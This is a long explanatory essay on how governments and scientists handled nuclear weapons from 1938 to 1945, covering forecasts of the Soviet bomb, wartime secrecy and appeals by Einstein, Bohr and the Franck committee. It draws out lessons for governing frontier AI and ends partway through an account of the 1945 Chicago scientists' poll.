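# What early nuclear history teaches about governing a powerful technology before it is understood, and how it applies to AI

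## What did governments face in 1945, and why is it compared with AI?

Nuclear weapons get their explosive force from the nuclei of atoms. The United States built the first ones in secret during the Second World War, tested one in July 1945 and dropped two on Japanese cities that August. Estimates of the number killed by the end of the year range from about 110,000 to 210,000. One aircraft could now destroy a city. With almost no experience to guide them, governments had to decide who should control such a weapon, whether to share or forbid the technology behind it, and what armies were now for. In the 2020s, a growing number of AI researchers, company heads and officials have claimed that governments are in a similar position with artificial intelligence.

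### Fission and the bomb

A uranium nucleus can split into two lighter nuclei when it absorbs a neutron, an uncharged particle found in atomic nuclei. This process, called fission, releases tens of millions of times more energy per atom than burning does. It also releases two or three neutrons, each of which can split another nucleus, creating a chain reaction. If every fission sets off two more, about eighty doublings can split the nuclei in roughly a kilogram of uranium, which takes around a millionth of a second in a bomb. Most natural uranium will not sustain such a reaction. A bomb needs fissile material, whose nuclei even a slow neutron can split. The main kinds are uranium-235, which makes up 0.7 per cent of natural uranium, and plutonium-239, which reactors produce from the rest. Making enough of either takes large, expensive plants. Much nuclear policy depends on this, because inspectors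 can look for a plant and governments can withhold ore.

Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons in 1934, but almost five years passed before anyone realised that the neutrons were splitting the nuclei, as Segrè (1989), a participant, recalls in *The Discovery of Nuclear Fission*. In Berlin, the radiochemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that the nuclei broke into two roughly equal pieces, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Hahn wrote to his former colleague Lise Meitner, and she and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out the explanation over the Christmas holiday of 1938, as APS's *December 1938* recounts. The Berlin results appeared in print on 6 January 1939, according to Atomic Archive's chronology. By 25 January, the physicist Leo Szilard was writing to the financier Lewis Strauss about the "very sensational new development", in a letter quoted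 in Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Nuclear Fission*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1938 | Hahn and Strassmann split uranium; Meitner and Frisch explain the result |
| 16 July 1945 | The United States explodes the first atomic bomb, in the Trinity test in New Mexico |
| 6 and 9 August 1945 | American aircraft bomb Hiroshima and Nagasaki; Japan announces its surrender on 15 August |
| 29 August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb, in Kazakhstan |
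| 1 November 1952 | The United States explodes the first full-scale hydrogen device, at about 10 megatons |
| 22 November 1955 | The Soviet Union tests a true two-stage hydrogen bomb, after a smaller partial design in August 1953 |
| October 1962 | Soviet missiles in Cuba bring the two countries close to nuclear war |

The United States bombed Hiroshima less than seven years after the discovery of fission, and its monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted a little over four years. The US government learned that the monopoly had ended when paper filters on British and American weather aircraft picked up radioactive debris from the Soviet test. Even then, some senior officials would not believe it until they saw further evidence, according to the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy at West Point.

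A hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to force hydrogen nuclei together, and designers can make it more powerful by adding fuel and stages, with no obvious upper limit. The device tested in 1952 had about 700 times the force of the Hiroshima bomb, but it was far too bulky to use as a weapon. By 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union both had hydrogen bombs that aircraft and missiles could deliver, so the leaders who managed the Cuban crisis faced a much greater danger than their predecessors had in 1945.

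### Who decided, and who knew

Very few people took part in the wartime decisions. Franklin Roosevelt approved a large research effort in October 1941 and kept questions of policy to himself and five others: the vice president, the secretary of war, the army chief of staff and two science administrators. The army took over in 1942. General Leslie Groves, who ran what became the Manhattan Project, divided the work so that most of the people building the plants did not know their purpose. Congress approved the money largely without knowing what it was for. When a Senate committee on war spending began to ask about one of the sites in 1943, the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, telephoned the committee's chairman, Harry Truman, and asked him to leave the matter alone. Truman agreed. He got his first full briefing on the bomb on 25 April 1945, thirteen days after Roosevelt's death made him president.

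Even the use of the bomb depended less on presidential decisions than people tend to suppose. Truman accepted plans that were already well advanced when he took office. Under the written order of 25 July 1945, the air force was to drop the first bomb after about 3 August, weather permitting, and further ones as they became ready, so Nagasaki needed no new order from the White House. On 10 August, Truman for the first time forbade further atomic attacks without his express approval. American presidents have kept that power since, and today the president alone can order a nuclear launch, according to the defence-policy site War on the Rocks.

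Secrecy had a serious purpose, since the scientists feared that Germany would get the bomb first. It also limited how people could object. A physicist with doubts could send a memorandum up the chain of command or talk to colleagues who had clearance, but could not go to a newspaper or a member of Congress. The public first heard of the bomb when Truman announced that it had destroyed part of Hiroshima. Soviet intelligence had sources inside the project, so Moscow knew more about it than Truman had as vice president. Zaidi and Dafoe, whose work Hatz (2025) reviews in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, argue that secrecy of this kind can badly damage both an organisation's own deliberation and the trust needed to cooperate with rivals. The wartime record gives their argument some support. The men at the top had good technical advice, but hardly anyone outside their circle could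 question their assumptions about the war or the Soviet Union.

### Some terms

If two hostile states have nuclear weapons, or soon will, each needs a way to keep the other from using them. One way is deterrence, which means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it would gain. The American strategist Bernard Brodie wrote in 1946, in a passage that the Modern War Institute quotes, that the chief purpose of the military had been to win wars and "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them". But a threat of retaliation is weak if the enemy can first destroy the forces that would carry it out. A state therefore wants second-strike capability, which means forces that can survive a surprise attack and still inflict unacceptable damage. Submarines with missiles suit this purpose well because an attacker has to find them first, whereas bombers lined up at a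 few known airfields are easy to target.

The other approach is international control, which means placing a dangerous technology, or its key materials, under a body with authority over states. This goes further than a treaty in which each government promises to restrain itself. Under the plans of 1946, as Hatz summarises them, an international organisation would have controlled the raw materials and held a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. Today's International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear plants and reports what it finds, has far less power.

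Parties could cheat on either kind of agreement. Verification is how one party checks that another is complying. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has said that a real pause in AI development would require several leading laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. It pointed to the precedent of the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union scrapped a whole class of missiles and inspected each other's sites. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes the company's worry that such arrangements took decades to build.

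Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so the systems it refers to change every few months. Some writers on governance use the term more narrowly, for models that might be dangerous. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI with roughly human-level abilities in all areas. Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. The word may not have this meaning in recent news, because President Donald Trump has taken to calling AI in general "super intelligence". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* follows his usage, writing "SI" where other outlets would write "AI".

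### The comparison with AI

People compare AI with nuclear technology in 1945 because, in both cases, experts warn about a technology whose effects are in dispute, rivals compete to have it first, and early choices about it may be hard to undo.

Leaders in industry and government disagree about how dangerous AI is. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote of superintelligence that "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control", in an essay reported in The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Eight days earlier Alexandr Wang, who heads AI at Meta, had said that how humanity acts over the next year "will have great consequence", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Trump, speaking in China the same month, called the technology "almost completely good" with "some bad elements", as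 VOA reports. Specialists disagree too. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from RAND and Perry World House, presents differing views on whether AGI would upset the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive power into more hands, and whether the race itself is more dangerous than the uncertain period before AGI arrives.

The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips to keep its lead in AI, and American companies also compete with one another. The Business Times reports that when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced a delay of at least six weeks in training a new model, he called that "very substantial" among companies that are rarely more than a few months apart. The claim that early choices will be hard to undo is more speculative. Some clearly will be, since nobody can recall the copies of a model's weights, the numbers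 that make it work, once a developer publishes them. It is only a prediction that the larger choices, such as which country leads or whether states ever agree on limits, will also be hard to undo.

Officials and executives often compare AI with nuclear weapons, but for opposite purposes. War on the Rocks called the comparison "now ubiquitous" in September 2026. It notes that the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, described the AI race as "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. For Wright, the history is a reason to build quickly. In September 2026, a candidate for secretary-general of the United Nations used the comparison to call for AI regulation akin to that for nuclear weapons, according to Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026).

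Amodei's own comparison is more qualified than either. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he wrote that AI resets geopolitics "like nuclear weapons, but potentially even more so", and he wants democracies to form a coalition that shares chips among its members and denies them to adversaries. For now, though, he thinks cars, aircraft and drugs are a better model for domestic regulation. He allows that the most powerful systems may come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials", perhaps soon, and that governments might then need harsher rules. Amodei sells the technology he is warning about, and the historian Adam Tooze, in *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* ("Artificial intelligence is not the new 'Manhattan Project'"), observes that when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for a slower pace, people immediately suspected them of wanting rules that would protect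 their market position. This commercial interest is a reason to look for corroboration, but it does not make the warnings false.

People who compare AI with nuclear technology also disagree about which point in nuclear history matches the present. Several of the 43 studies that Hatz reviews look to the years from 1938 to 1945, when scientists knew that a bomb was possible in theory but nobody had yet built one. People who talk of a Manhattan Project for AI place the present in about 1942. Tooze objects that the kind of existential risk Silicon Valley now discusses entered the nuclear arms race only with the hydrogen bomb, in the 1950s. The choice of date matters because most of the options a government had in 1939 were gone by 1952. A separate question is how far AI resembles nuclear technology in other ways, given that private companies build AI and sell it to the public.

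### Three questions that people run together

People who cite the nuclear case tend to assume that experts saw what was coming, governments ignored them, and the world was worse off as a result. These are three separate claims, and any of them could be false while the others are true. An appeal here means a public or private request by experts or officials that a government change its policy or strategic assumptions. Scientists and officials made many appeals between 1939 and 1946, and more later.

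The experts might have understood the physics but misjudged the politics, or foreseen the danger but not when it would come. Correct forecasts look more impressive in hindsight, so any assessment of what the experts knew has to count the failed forecasts too.

A government can adopt a policy that experts asked for, but for its own reasons, such as fear of a rival or the cost of an arms race. A policy change that follows an appeal is therefore weak evidence that the appeal caused it. Internal government documents that show who read what and when they changed their minds are much better evidence.

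Whether listening would have helped is the hardest question to settle, since it depends on events that never happened, including what Stalin would have done with a different American offer. It is also the most uncomfortable question for AI. Amodei concedes that in 2023 and 2024, when his company already thought AI might one day help people make biological weapons, nobody knew what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. He argues that a law from those years could easily have imposed pointless duties on developers and missed the main dangers.

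## How well did experts foresee the nuclear age?

From 1942 onwards, scientists and officials made nuclear forecasts specific enough to score. The forecasters in the table include Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the two science administrators among Roosevelt's few policy advisers. The Franck committee, led by the physicist James Franck, was a group of scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory. Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz were physicists writing for the public, and C. P. Snow was a British novelist who had trained as a scientist.

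| Forecast | Author | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bomb equal to several thousand tons of TNT, ready by early 1944 | Bush and Conant | June 1942 | First test in July 1945, at over 20,000 tons |
| A uranium bomb ready about 1 August 1945, at 8,000 to 20,000 tons | Groves | April 1945 | Right: about 15,000 tons at Hiroshima on 6 August |
| Bombs might ultimately reach 100,000 tons | Groves | April 1945 | About 10 million tons in 1952 |
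| The Soviets could have a bomb in three or four years | Bush and Conant | September 1944 | Just under five years |
| Rivals might overcome the American head start three or four years after the bomb's first use | Franck committee | June 1945 | Soviet test four years and three weeks after Hiroshima |
| Fifteen to twenty years, if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy | Groves | November 1945 | Three years and nine months |
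| Five years | Bethe and Seitz | 1946 | About three and a half years |
| Most probably mid-1953 | CIA and other agencies | July 1949 | Eight weeks later |
| A nuclear explosion will not ignite the air | Manhattan Project physicists | 1942 to 1946 | Right |
| The Castle Bravo device will yield about 6 megatons | Los Alamos designers | 1954 | About 15 megatons |
| An arms race will follow the bomb's first use | Franck committee | June 1945 | Right |
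| Human extinction, barbarism or world government by 2000 | Bertrand Russell | 1951 | None of them |
| Without arms limits, some bombs will certainly go off within ten years | C. P. Snow | 1960 | No use in war, though both arsenals grew |
| 15 to 25 nuclear-armed states by the 1970s | John F. Kennedy | 1963 | Six by 1973, nine today |

### The American monopoly

The officials who ran the Manhattan Project expected the United States to lose its nuclear monopoly, but they disagreed about how long it would last. In April 1945, Stimson wrote in a briefing for Truman that no other nation could match the American position for some years, but that the United States could not hold it indefinitely (*Memorandum discussed with the President*, 1945). Truman, however, thought the Soviets would never match the American achievement, according to Houghton (*(W)Archives*, 2014).

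Bush and Conant gave their estimate of three or four years in a paper for Stimson, according to the US Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*. Bush feared that an Anglo-American attempt to keep the bomb to themselves would drive the Soviets to extraordinary efforts. *The Franck Report* (1945), which urged the government to demonstrate the bomb before using it on a city, drew on its committee's knowledge of Soviet science. It said that Russian physicists had understood the basic facts in 1940 and could "retrace our steps within a few years", even if the Americans tried to hide them. It also rejected the idea that controlling uranium ore would provide safety. The Soviet Union covered about a sixth of the world's land, and the committee thought it reckless to assume that it had no big deposits.

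General Groves knew more about the Manhattan Project than anyone, yet he made the worst estimates of how long the Soviet Union would need to build a bomb. In *How Long Until Armageddon?*, the historian Michael Gordin found that Groves gave three different ranges in three months of 1945: seven to ten years at a normal peacetime pace in September, five to twenty years in October, and fifteen to twenty in November.

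One was Soviet industry, and Groves had asked the American companies that built his plants how well the Soviets could build their own. A DuPont official who had dealt with an ammonia plant in Moscow told him that Soviet workers let machinery "pound itself to death", as Houghton recounts. DuPont's president thought the Soviets would need at least four or five years to build a plutonium plant like the one at Hanford, in Washington State, even with the basic plans. A Union Carbide vice president estimated at least ten years for a plant to separate uranium-235 by pumping gas through fine barriers. But the Soviets needed only one route to a bomb and took the plutonium route first, so the relevant estimate was the DuPont president's, which was much shorter than twenty years.

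The other reason was uranium. Groves chaired the Combined Development Trust, an Anglo-American body that bought up ore abroad. In December 1945 he wrote that the Trust countries controlled 97 per cent of current world output (*The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*, 1945). He judged that the Soviets could not use their own poor ores "unless costs of production are completely disregarded". Stalin did disregard them, ordering a crash programme immediately after Hiroshima and telling its scientific head, Igor Kurchatov, that he could have whatever he asked for, as The New York Review of Books relates. Gordin thinks Groves was right about the obstacles, since ore and industry slowed the Soviets more than physics did. Groves's mistake was to assume normal circumstances, when Stalin could strip factories from occupied Europe and starve the civilian economy to pay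 for a bomb.

In September 1945, Truman's advisers gave him estimates of four to twenty years for how long the American nuclear monopoly would last. In *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*, Patterson argued that even twenty years was short enough to justify trying to prevent an arms race, so the exact length hardly mattered for his policy. It mattered a great deal to Groves, who expected the monopoly to give the United States a long-term military and diplomatic advantage.

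### How the CIA missed the date

In October 1946, analysts at the organisation that became the CIA the next year expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they had settled on mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. Steury (2005) observes in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* that further work had made the estimate more precise but less accurate. The CIA issued the same dates again on 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test. Burr reports in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* that its analysts repeated the mid-1953 date three days before Truman announced that the test had happened.

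The analysts had little direct evidence, so they reasoned from geology and the American timetable. Pre-war surveys showed very little rich uranium ore in the Soviet Union. But an informant at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium of that purity had no plausible use except in making uranium metal, and shipping papers showed some of it going to a Soviet uranium plant. The analysts calculated that the Soviets could have been making as much as 60 tons of uranium metal a month, but decided this was impossible because the known ore reserves could not support it, Steury writes. They had used their assumption about ore to reject the best evidence against it. The Soviets were already mining usable deposits in the Urals.

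By the summer of 1949 the analysts had also found proof of a large Soviet heavy-water programme. Heavy water and graphite can both slow neutrons in a reactor that makes plutonium. R. Gordon Arneson, who handled atomic matters at the State Department, wrote in a covering note that heavy-water reactors alone could not produce enough fuel for a bomb before mid-1951. The agencies had not heard even a low-grade rumour of suitable Soviet graphite, although he did not rule out that the Soviets had it. But the Soviets had been running a graphite reactor since June 1948, and it made the plutonium for their first bomb.

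### What espionage changed

The physicist Klaus Fuchs offered his services to Soviet intelligence in 1941 while working on the British bomb project, and later worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American bombs. According to the historian David Holloway, whose work Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) summarises, Fuchs gave the Soviets key information about implosion. Implosion uses explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium until it becomes dense enough for a chain reaction. The Americans still had serious problems with this method in April 1945. The first Soviet bomb closely copied the implosion bomb dropped on Nagasaki.

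Spies could tell Soviet scientists which methods worked, though they could not supply uranium or build reactors. The Americans had begun three major plants at once, expecting at least one method to fail. The Federation of American Scientists cites estimates that secrets from the West saved Soviet scientists about two years. If that is right, without spies the Soviets would have tested their bomb in about 1951, the year Bethe and Seitz had predicted. Espionage would then explain all of Bethe and Seitz's error but only about half of the CIA's.

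In Groves (1945), *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, Groves reported that the Russians had been using espionage to seek details of the project since early 1943. Yet Gordin finds that he seems to have left Soviet espionage out of his forecasts. As late as July 1950, months after Fuchs had confessed to spying, CIA analysts maintained that the Soviets had gained nothing from their spies.

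Gordin also finds that people with more access to secrets tended to predict a longer American monopoly. They knew how hard the work had been and how much ore Groves had bought, but only the Soviets knew how the Soviet project was going. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, wrote in 1948 that a Soviet bomb was a long way off, and later called this "a bad guess". Institutional interests also influenced the predictions. Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010), drawing on Gordin's book, identifies the air force as the only institution that got the date right. But the air force benefited from a sense of urgency because it would deliver American atomic bombs, while the navy preferred a later date.

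Many forecasters also failed to say what they were predicting. "Five years" could refer to a working reactor, a test or a usable stockpile. People gave the same figure in 1945, 1947 and 1949, so the predicted date moved later each time.

### Physical effects

Early estimates of the bomb's power were mostly too low. In June 1942 Bush and Conant told Roosevelt to expect a bomb equivalent to several thousand tons of TNT, as the historian Alex Wellerstein describes in Restricted Data. In April 1945 Groves expected 4,000 to 6,000 tons from the implosion bomb, about a quarter of what it delivered. He put the ultimate limit at 100,000 tons, which is harder to explain because physicists on the project had been discussing a hydrogen bomb since 1942.

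At a meeting in Berkeley in the summer of 1942, Edward Teller raised the possibility that a fission bomb might heat the air enough for its nitrogen nuclei to fuse, and that the energy released might heat more air until the whole atmosphere burned. Bethe soon found this extremely unlikely. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller later explained why in the Los Alamos report *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (LA-602, 1946).

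The three physicists compared the rate at which hot air gains energy from nitrogen fusion with the rate at which it loses energy as electrons radiate it away. The burning can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss. Nobody had good measurements of how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they assumed a rate that they considered extravagantly high. Even then, the losses were larger at every temperature. The margin was narrowest at around 100 billion degrees, where the losses were still about 1.6 times the gains. No bomb then under consideration could bring a large enough volume of air anywhere near that temperature. The figure of 1.6 also left out a further kind of energy loss, which made the result safer still. The physicists nevertheless called for more work, because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. Their report is dated a year after the first nuclear test, but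 they had done the essential calculations before the test.

Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb that the United States tested at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954, had a yield two and a half times the forecast because its designers misjudged how its fuel would react. The fuel combined deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, with lithium, of which about 40 per cent was lithium-6 and most of the rest lithium-7. When a neutron hits lithium-6, it produces tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen that fuses readily with deuterium. The designers counted on this reaction and treated lithium-7 as nearly inert, but a fast enough neutron breaks lithium-7 into helium and tritium and releases another neutron. The extra tritium fed more fusion, and the extra neutrons split more of the uranium around the fuel. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, causing an international outcry.

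These two calculations show why how people treat an unknown matters more than their skill at calculating. LA-602 assumed the worst about how fast nitrogen fuses because the rate was unknown. The Bravo designers did not know they were missing a reaction, and more precise work on lithium-6 would not have revealed it.

American planners also left fire out of their damage estimates, even though it had destroyed much of Hiroshima. In *Whole World on Fire* (2004), the sociologist Lynn Eden traces how they relied on blast alone for more than half a century. The air force had learned in the Second World War to calculate what high explosive did to particular buildings, and it built its methods and expertise around blast. Planners argued that fire damage was too hard to predict because it depends on weather and on what there is to burn. Eden answers that a large nuclear weapon starts so many fires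 at once that they merge fairly predictably into one, which often destroys a much larger area than the blast does. If she is right, the planners understated the deaths their plans would cause and asked for more weapons than they needed.

Smoke from such fires would also cause nuclear winter, the proposed collapse in temperature after a nuclear war. Soot from burning cities would rise high into the atmosphere, where rain cannot wash it out, and block sunlight. Paul Crutzen and John Birks drew attention to the smoke in 1982, and Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues published the first model of the cooling in *Nuclear Winter* (1983). In their main case, a 5,000-megaton war, temperatures in the interiors of continents fell to between −15°C and −25°C. Their model had no winds to spread the smoke and no oceans to supply heat. In 1986, Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional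 model and found much milder cooling.

Researchers still dispute how much a nuclear war would cool the climate. In 2007 Alan Robock and colleagues put 150 million tonnes of soot into a modern climate model and found average global cooling of 7 to 8 degrees lasting for years. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos modeled a smaller war between India and Pakistan and calculated that too little soot would reach the upper atmosphere to cool the climate much. Robock's group objected that Reisner's had simulated an area with too little to burn. Climate models can now show fairly well what a given amount of soot would do, but how much would burn and how high the smoke would rise are much less certain.

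### War and politics

Experts foresaw the arms race better than any other political development. The Franck committee expected it to begin "not later than the morning after" the first demonstration of the bomb (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, 2011). The two sides had some 57,000 nuclear weapons between them when the Cold War ended, according to Carl Robichaud, a nuclear-weapons grantmaker, in an Asterisk article on proliferation.

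Few people foresaw a long arms race without nuclear war. In *The Future of Man* (1951), Bertrand Russell predicted extinction, barbarism or a single world government by the end of the century, unless something quite unforeseeable happened. In a 1946 radio discussion, *The United Nations and the Bomb*, the chemist Harold Urey offered three choices: do nothing, attack before anyone else had the bomb, or establish international control. He thought doing nothing was the most likely. The United States and the Soviet Union went on to build large arsenals, threaten retaliation and negotiate partial limits, which none of Urey's choices really describes. Bernard Brodie and the economist Jacob Viner came closer in 1945 and 1946, when they argued that fear of retaliation might keep the peace, though neither had grounds to predict that such restraint would last eighty years.

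Those eighty years are also weak evidence that the pessimists were foolish. If the chance of nuclear use had been a constant 1 per cent a year, the chance of getting through eighty years without it would have been about 45 per cent (0.99 to the power of 80). At 3 per cent a year, it would have been about 9 per cent. The record is strong evidence against Snow's certainty, but we cannot tell from it whether the world was safe or was moderately dangerous and got lucky.

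Forecasts about the spread of nuclear weapons were too pessimistic. In 1960 the British politician Denis Healey wrote that no country able to build a bomb had yet resisted doing so. Kennedy's 1963 warning drew on a secret study that named eight countries likely to acquire the bomb by 1973. Only two of them, China and Israel, had it by then. Robichaud argues in Asterisk that forecasters had treated the obstacles as technical when most countries were making a political choice. Allies accepted American or Soviet protection rather than build their own weapons, and export controls and treaties made independent programs harder to pursue. The pessimism helped bring about these measures, so some of the forecasts may have failed because governments took them seriously.

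### What experts could and could not foresee

The same person could be an excellent forecaster on one subject and a poor one on another. In April 1945 Groves predicted to within days when his uranium bomb would be ready, but by November he was estimating that the Soviets would need fifteen to twenty years to build a bomb. He based the first forecast on reports from his own plants and the second mostly on assumptions. Experts did well when they had already identified the quantity that mattered and could measure it or set a limit on it. They did badly when their model left something out, such as a nuclear reaction, a spy or a dictator who did not care about cost. Nobody could tell from the experts' ranges that something was missing, because the ranges covered only the possibilities the experts had thought of.

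Predictions of when the Soviet Union would build a bomb ranged from two years to never, so someone was bound to be nearly right, and with hindsight people quote the Franck Report more often than Oppenheimer's 1948 letter. Even the Franck Report's best forecast was less accurate in its second half. It estimated that other nations would need three or four years to overcome the American head start. It also gave them eight or ten years to draw level if the United States kept working hard, but the Soviet Union took about twenty-five.

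## What did scientists and officials ask for between 1939 and 1946, and what did governments do?

Many of the people who made these forecasts also wanted governments to act on them. In 1939 physicists asked Washington to support uranium research. By 1944 a few of them wanted it to approach the Soviet Union before the bomb was ready, and after Hiroshima many more campaigned for civilian control of atomic energy at home and international control abroad. Washington supported the research and, after campaigning by the scientists and others, established civilian control, but it did not reach an agreement with the Soviet Union.

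### Einstein's letter

Leo Szilard, Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller, Hungarian refugees who feared that Germany would build a bomb first, persuaded Albert Einstein to write to President Roosevelt. In the *Einstein-Szilard Letter*, Einstein (1939) told Roosevelt that a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium was almost certainly achievable soon and that powerful bombs were conceivable, "though much less certain". He warned that such a bomb, carried by boat, might destroy a port, but that it might be too heavy for an aircraft. Physicists were then imagining a bomb made of tons of natural uranium rather than tens of kilograms of uranium-235.

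Einstein suggested that Roosevelt choose someone he trusted, perhaps without an official post, to keep government departments informed, secure a supply of uranium ore and find money for university laboratories, from private donors if need be. He did not ask for a weapons programme. As a reason to hurry, he noted at the end that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized, and that the son of a senior German official was attached to a Berlin institute where scientists were repeating American experiments.

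The economist Alexander Sachs took the letter to Roosevelt on 11 October 1939. Within days Roosevelt had set up a small uranium committee, which gave the physicists $6,000 for materials and then moved slowly. A stronger push came from Britain, where in March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both refugees working in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb might need only a kilogram or so of uranium-235. In the summer of 1941 a British committee concluded that a bomb could be ready in time to affect the war. Bush took the British findings to Roosevelt, who approved the large American effort that October. Einstein had got the president's attention two years earlier, for a request that cost almost nothing, but the British work made a bomb look practical. He therefore gets too much credit when people say he launched the Manhattan Project, as they often do and as the US National Archives does in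 its note to *Letter from Albert Einstein to President Franklin D. Roosevelt*.

### Bohr, Churchill and Roosevelt

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and joined the British and American bomb effort. He became convinced that an arms race would follow the war unless the Soviet Union learned of the bomb from the people building it. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the years 1944 to 1951 written with AI in mind, describes how he urged Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August to tell Moscow about the project and start talks on international control. In a memorandum for Roosevelt, he called for a complete exchange of information, cooperation among scientists and some guarantee of common security, but did not explain who would inspect what or what would happen to existing plants. He was much clearer about timing,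 arguing that the Soviets might take an approach before the bomb existed as a sign of confidence but would probably see a later one as a threat.

Churchill thought Bohr "very near the edge of mortal crimes" for discussing atomic matters with Soviet citizens. Roosevelt was friendlier, and Bohr left believing he had made an impression. A few weeks later Roosevelt and Churchill met at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, and initialled a short note dated 18 September, the *Hyde Park Aide-Mémoire* (Roosevelt and Churchill, 1944). They rejected the suggestion that they tell the world about "tube alloys", the British code name for the project, with a view to international control. They agreed that when a bomb was available they might, "after mature consideration", use it against Japan, and that their countries would keep collaborating after the war. They also wanted enquiries into Bohr's activities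 and steps to ensure that he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians".

Roosevelt had made these decisions without his own advisers. On 22 September he called Bush to the White House and, with Churchill's scientific adviser Lord Cherwell present, asked whether they could trust Bohr. *Bush's Memo of Conference* (1944) records Bush's second-hand understanding that Bohr wanted to disclose the project at once, use it to threaten Germany, and let the British and Americans control the bomb and keep the peace after the war. The last part is nearly the opposite of what Bohr wanted. Bush feared that too close a partnership with Britain would damage relations with Russia, but he felt unable to tell the president so in front of Cherwell. Three days later he complained to Stimson that Roosevelt had "thought the matter only part way through" (Bush, *Memorandum to Dr. Conant*, 1944).

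On 30 September Bush and Conant gave Stimson a proposal of their own. The United States would have shared the science with all countries, kept manufacturing and military details secret, and accepted inspections by an international organisation. Roosevelt died without deciding on it. His death also left the American side without a reliable copy of the Hyde Park note, so Stimson had to ask the British for one in the summer of 1945. Churchill sent him a photograph of the note, which a trusted officer had flown to the Potsdam conference (*Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*).

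Bohr had better access to political leaders than any other scientist discussed here, but it helped him little. Roosevelt and Churchill both valued the Anglo-American monopoly he wanted them to give up, and neither asked anyone to work out what his proposal would involve.

### The Chicago scientists and the Interim Committee

By the spring of 1945 the physicists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory had finished most of their work and had time to think about its consequences. Szilard tried to reach Roosevelt again, but the president died before they could meet. Truman's staff sent Szilard to James Byrnes, who was about to become secretary of state. Szilard met Byrnes on 28 May to warn of an arms race and left deeply depressed. He later recalled Byrnes telling him that the bomb might make the Soviets more manageable in Eastern Europe.

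The Franck committee finished its report on 11 June. It proposed that the United States demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations. The committee was less concerned with Japanese lives than with a future agreement on atomic weapons. It argued that the United States would soon be asking other countries to trust it in such an agreement, and that few would do so after a surprise attack on a city. Franck took the report to Washington but did not get to see Stimson. Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago project, left it at Stimson's office with a covering note pointing out that the committee had not considered the lives that using the bomb might save.

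Stimson took advice from a different group of scientists through the Interim Committee, which he had set up in May. Stimson (1947) writes in *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb* that the committee's work covered the whole field, from press statements to a bill for domestic control and recommendations on international control. Four physicists, Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Compton, advised the committee as a scientific panel. On 1 June, ten days before Franck's group finished, the committee recommended using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning, against a war plant surrounded by workers' houses.

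The panel did reconsider a demonstration. Members of the committee had already objected over lunch that the bomb might fail, that the Japanese might move prisoners of war to the site, and that there would be very few bombs to spare. On 16 June the four physicists replied that they could propose no technical demonstration likely to end the war. They added that they had no special competence in political or military problems, although whether Japan would surrender after seeing an explosion on an empty island was such a problem. Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that the panel "didn't know beans about the military situation in Japan".

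On 12 July the laboratory polled 150 of its scientists. The results were:

- 23 wanted to use the bomb in whatever way was militarily most effective.
- 69 wanted a "military demonstration in Japan", followed by a new chance to surrender before full use.
- 39 wanted a demonstration in the United States with Japanese observers.
- 16 wanted a public demonstration but no military use.
- 3 wanted to keep the weapon secret and not use it.

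In the poll, 83 per cent of respondents chose some kind of demonstration, but the most popular option was worded so vaguely that it could have meant either an attack on an isolated naval base or one like Hiroshima followed by a pause. Compton told the army that this option matched his own preference, and he did not take the poll as a protest against the plans.

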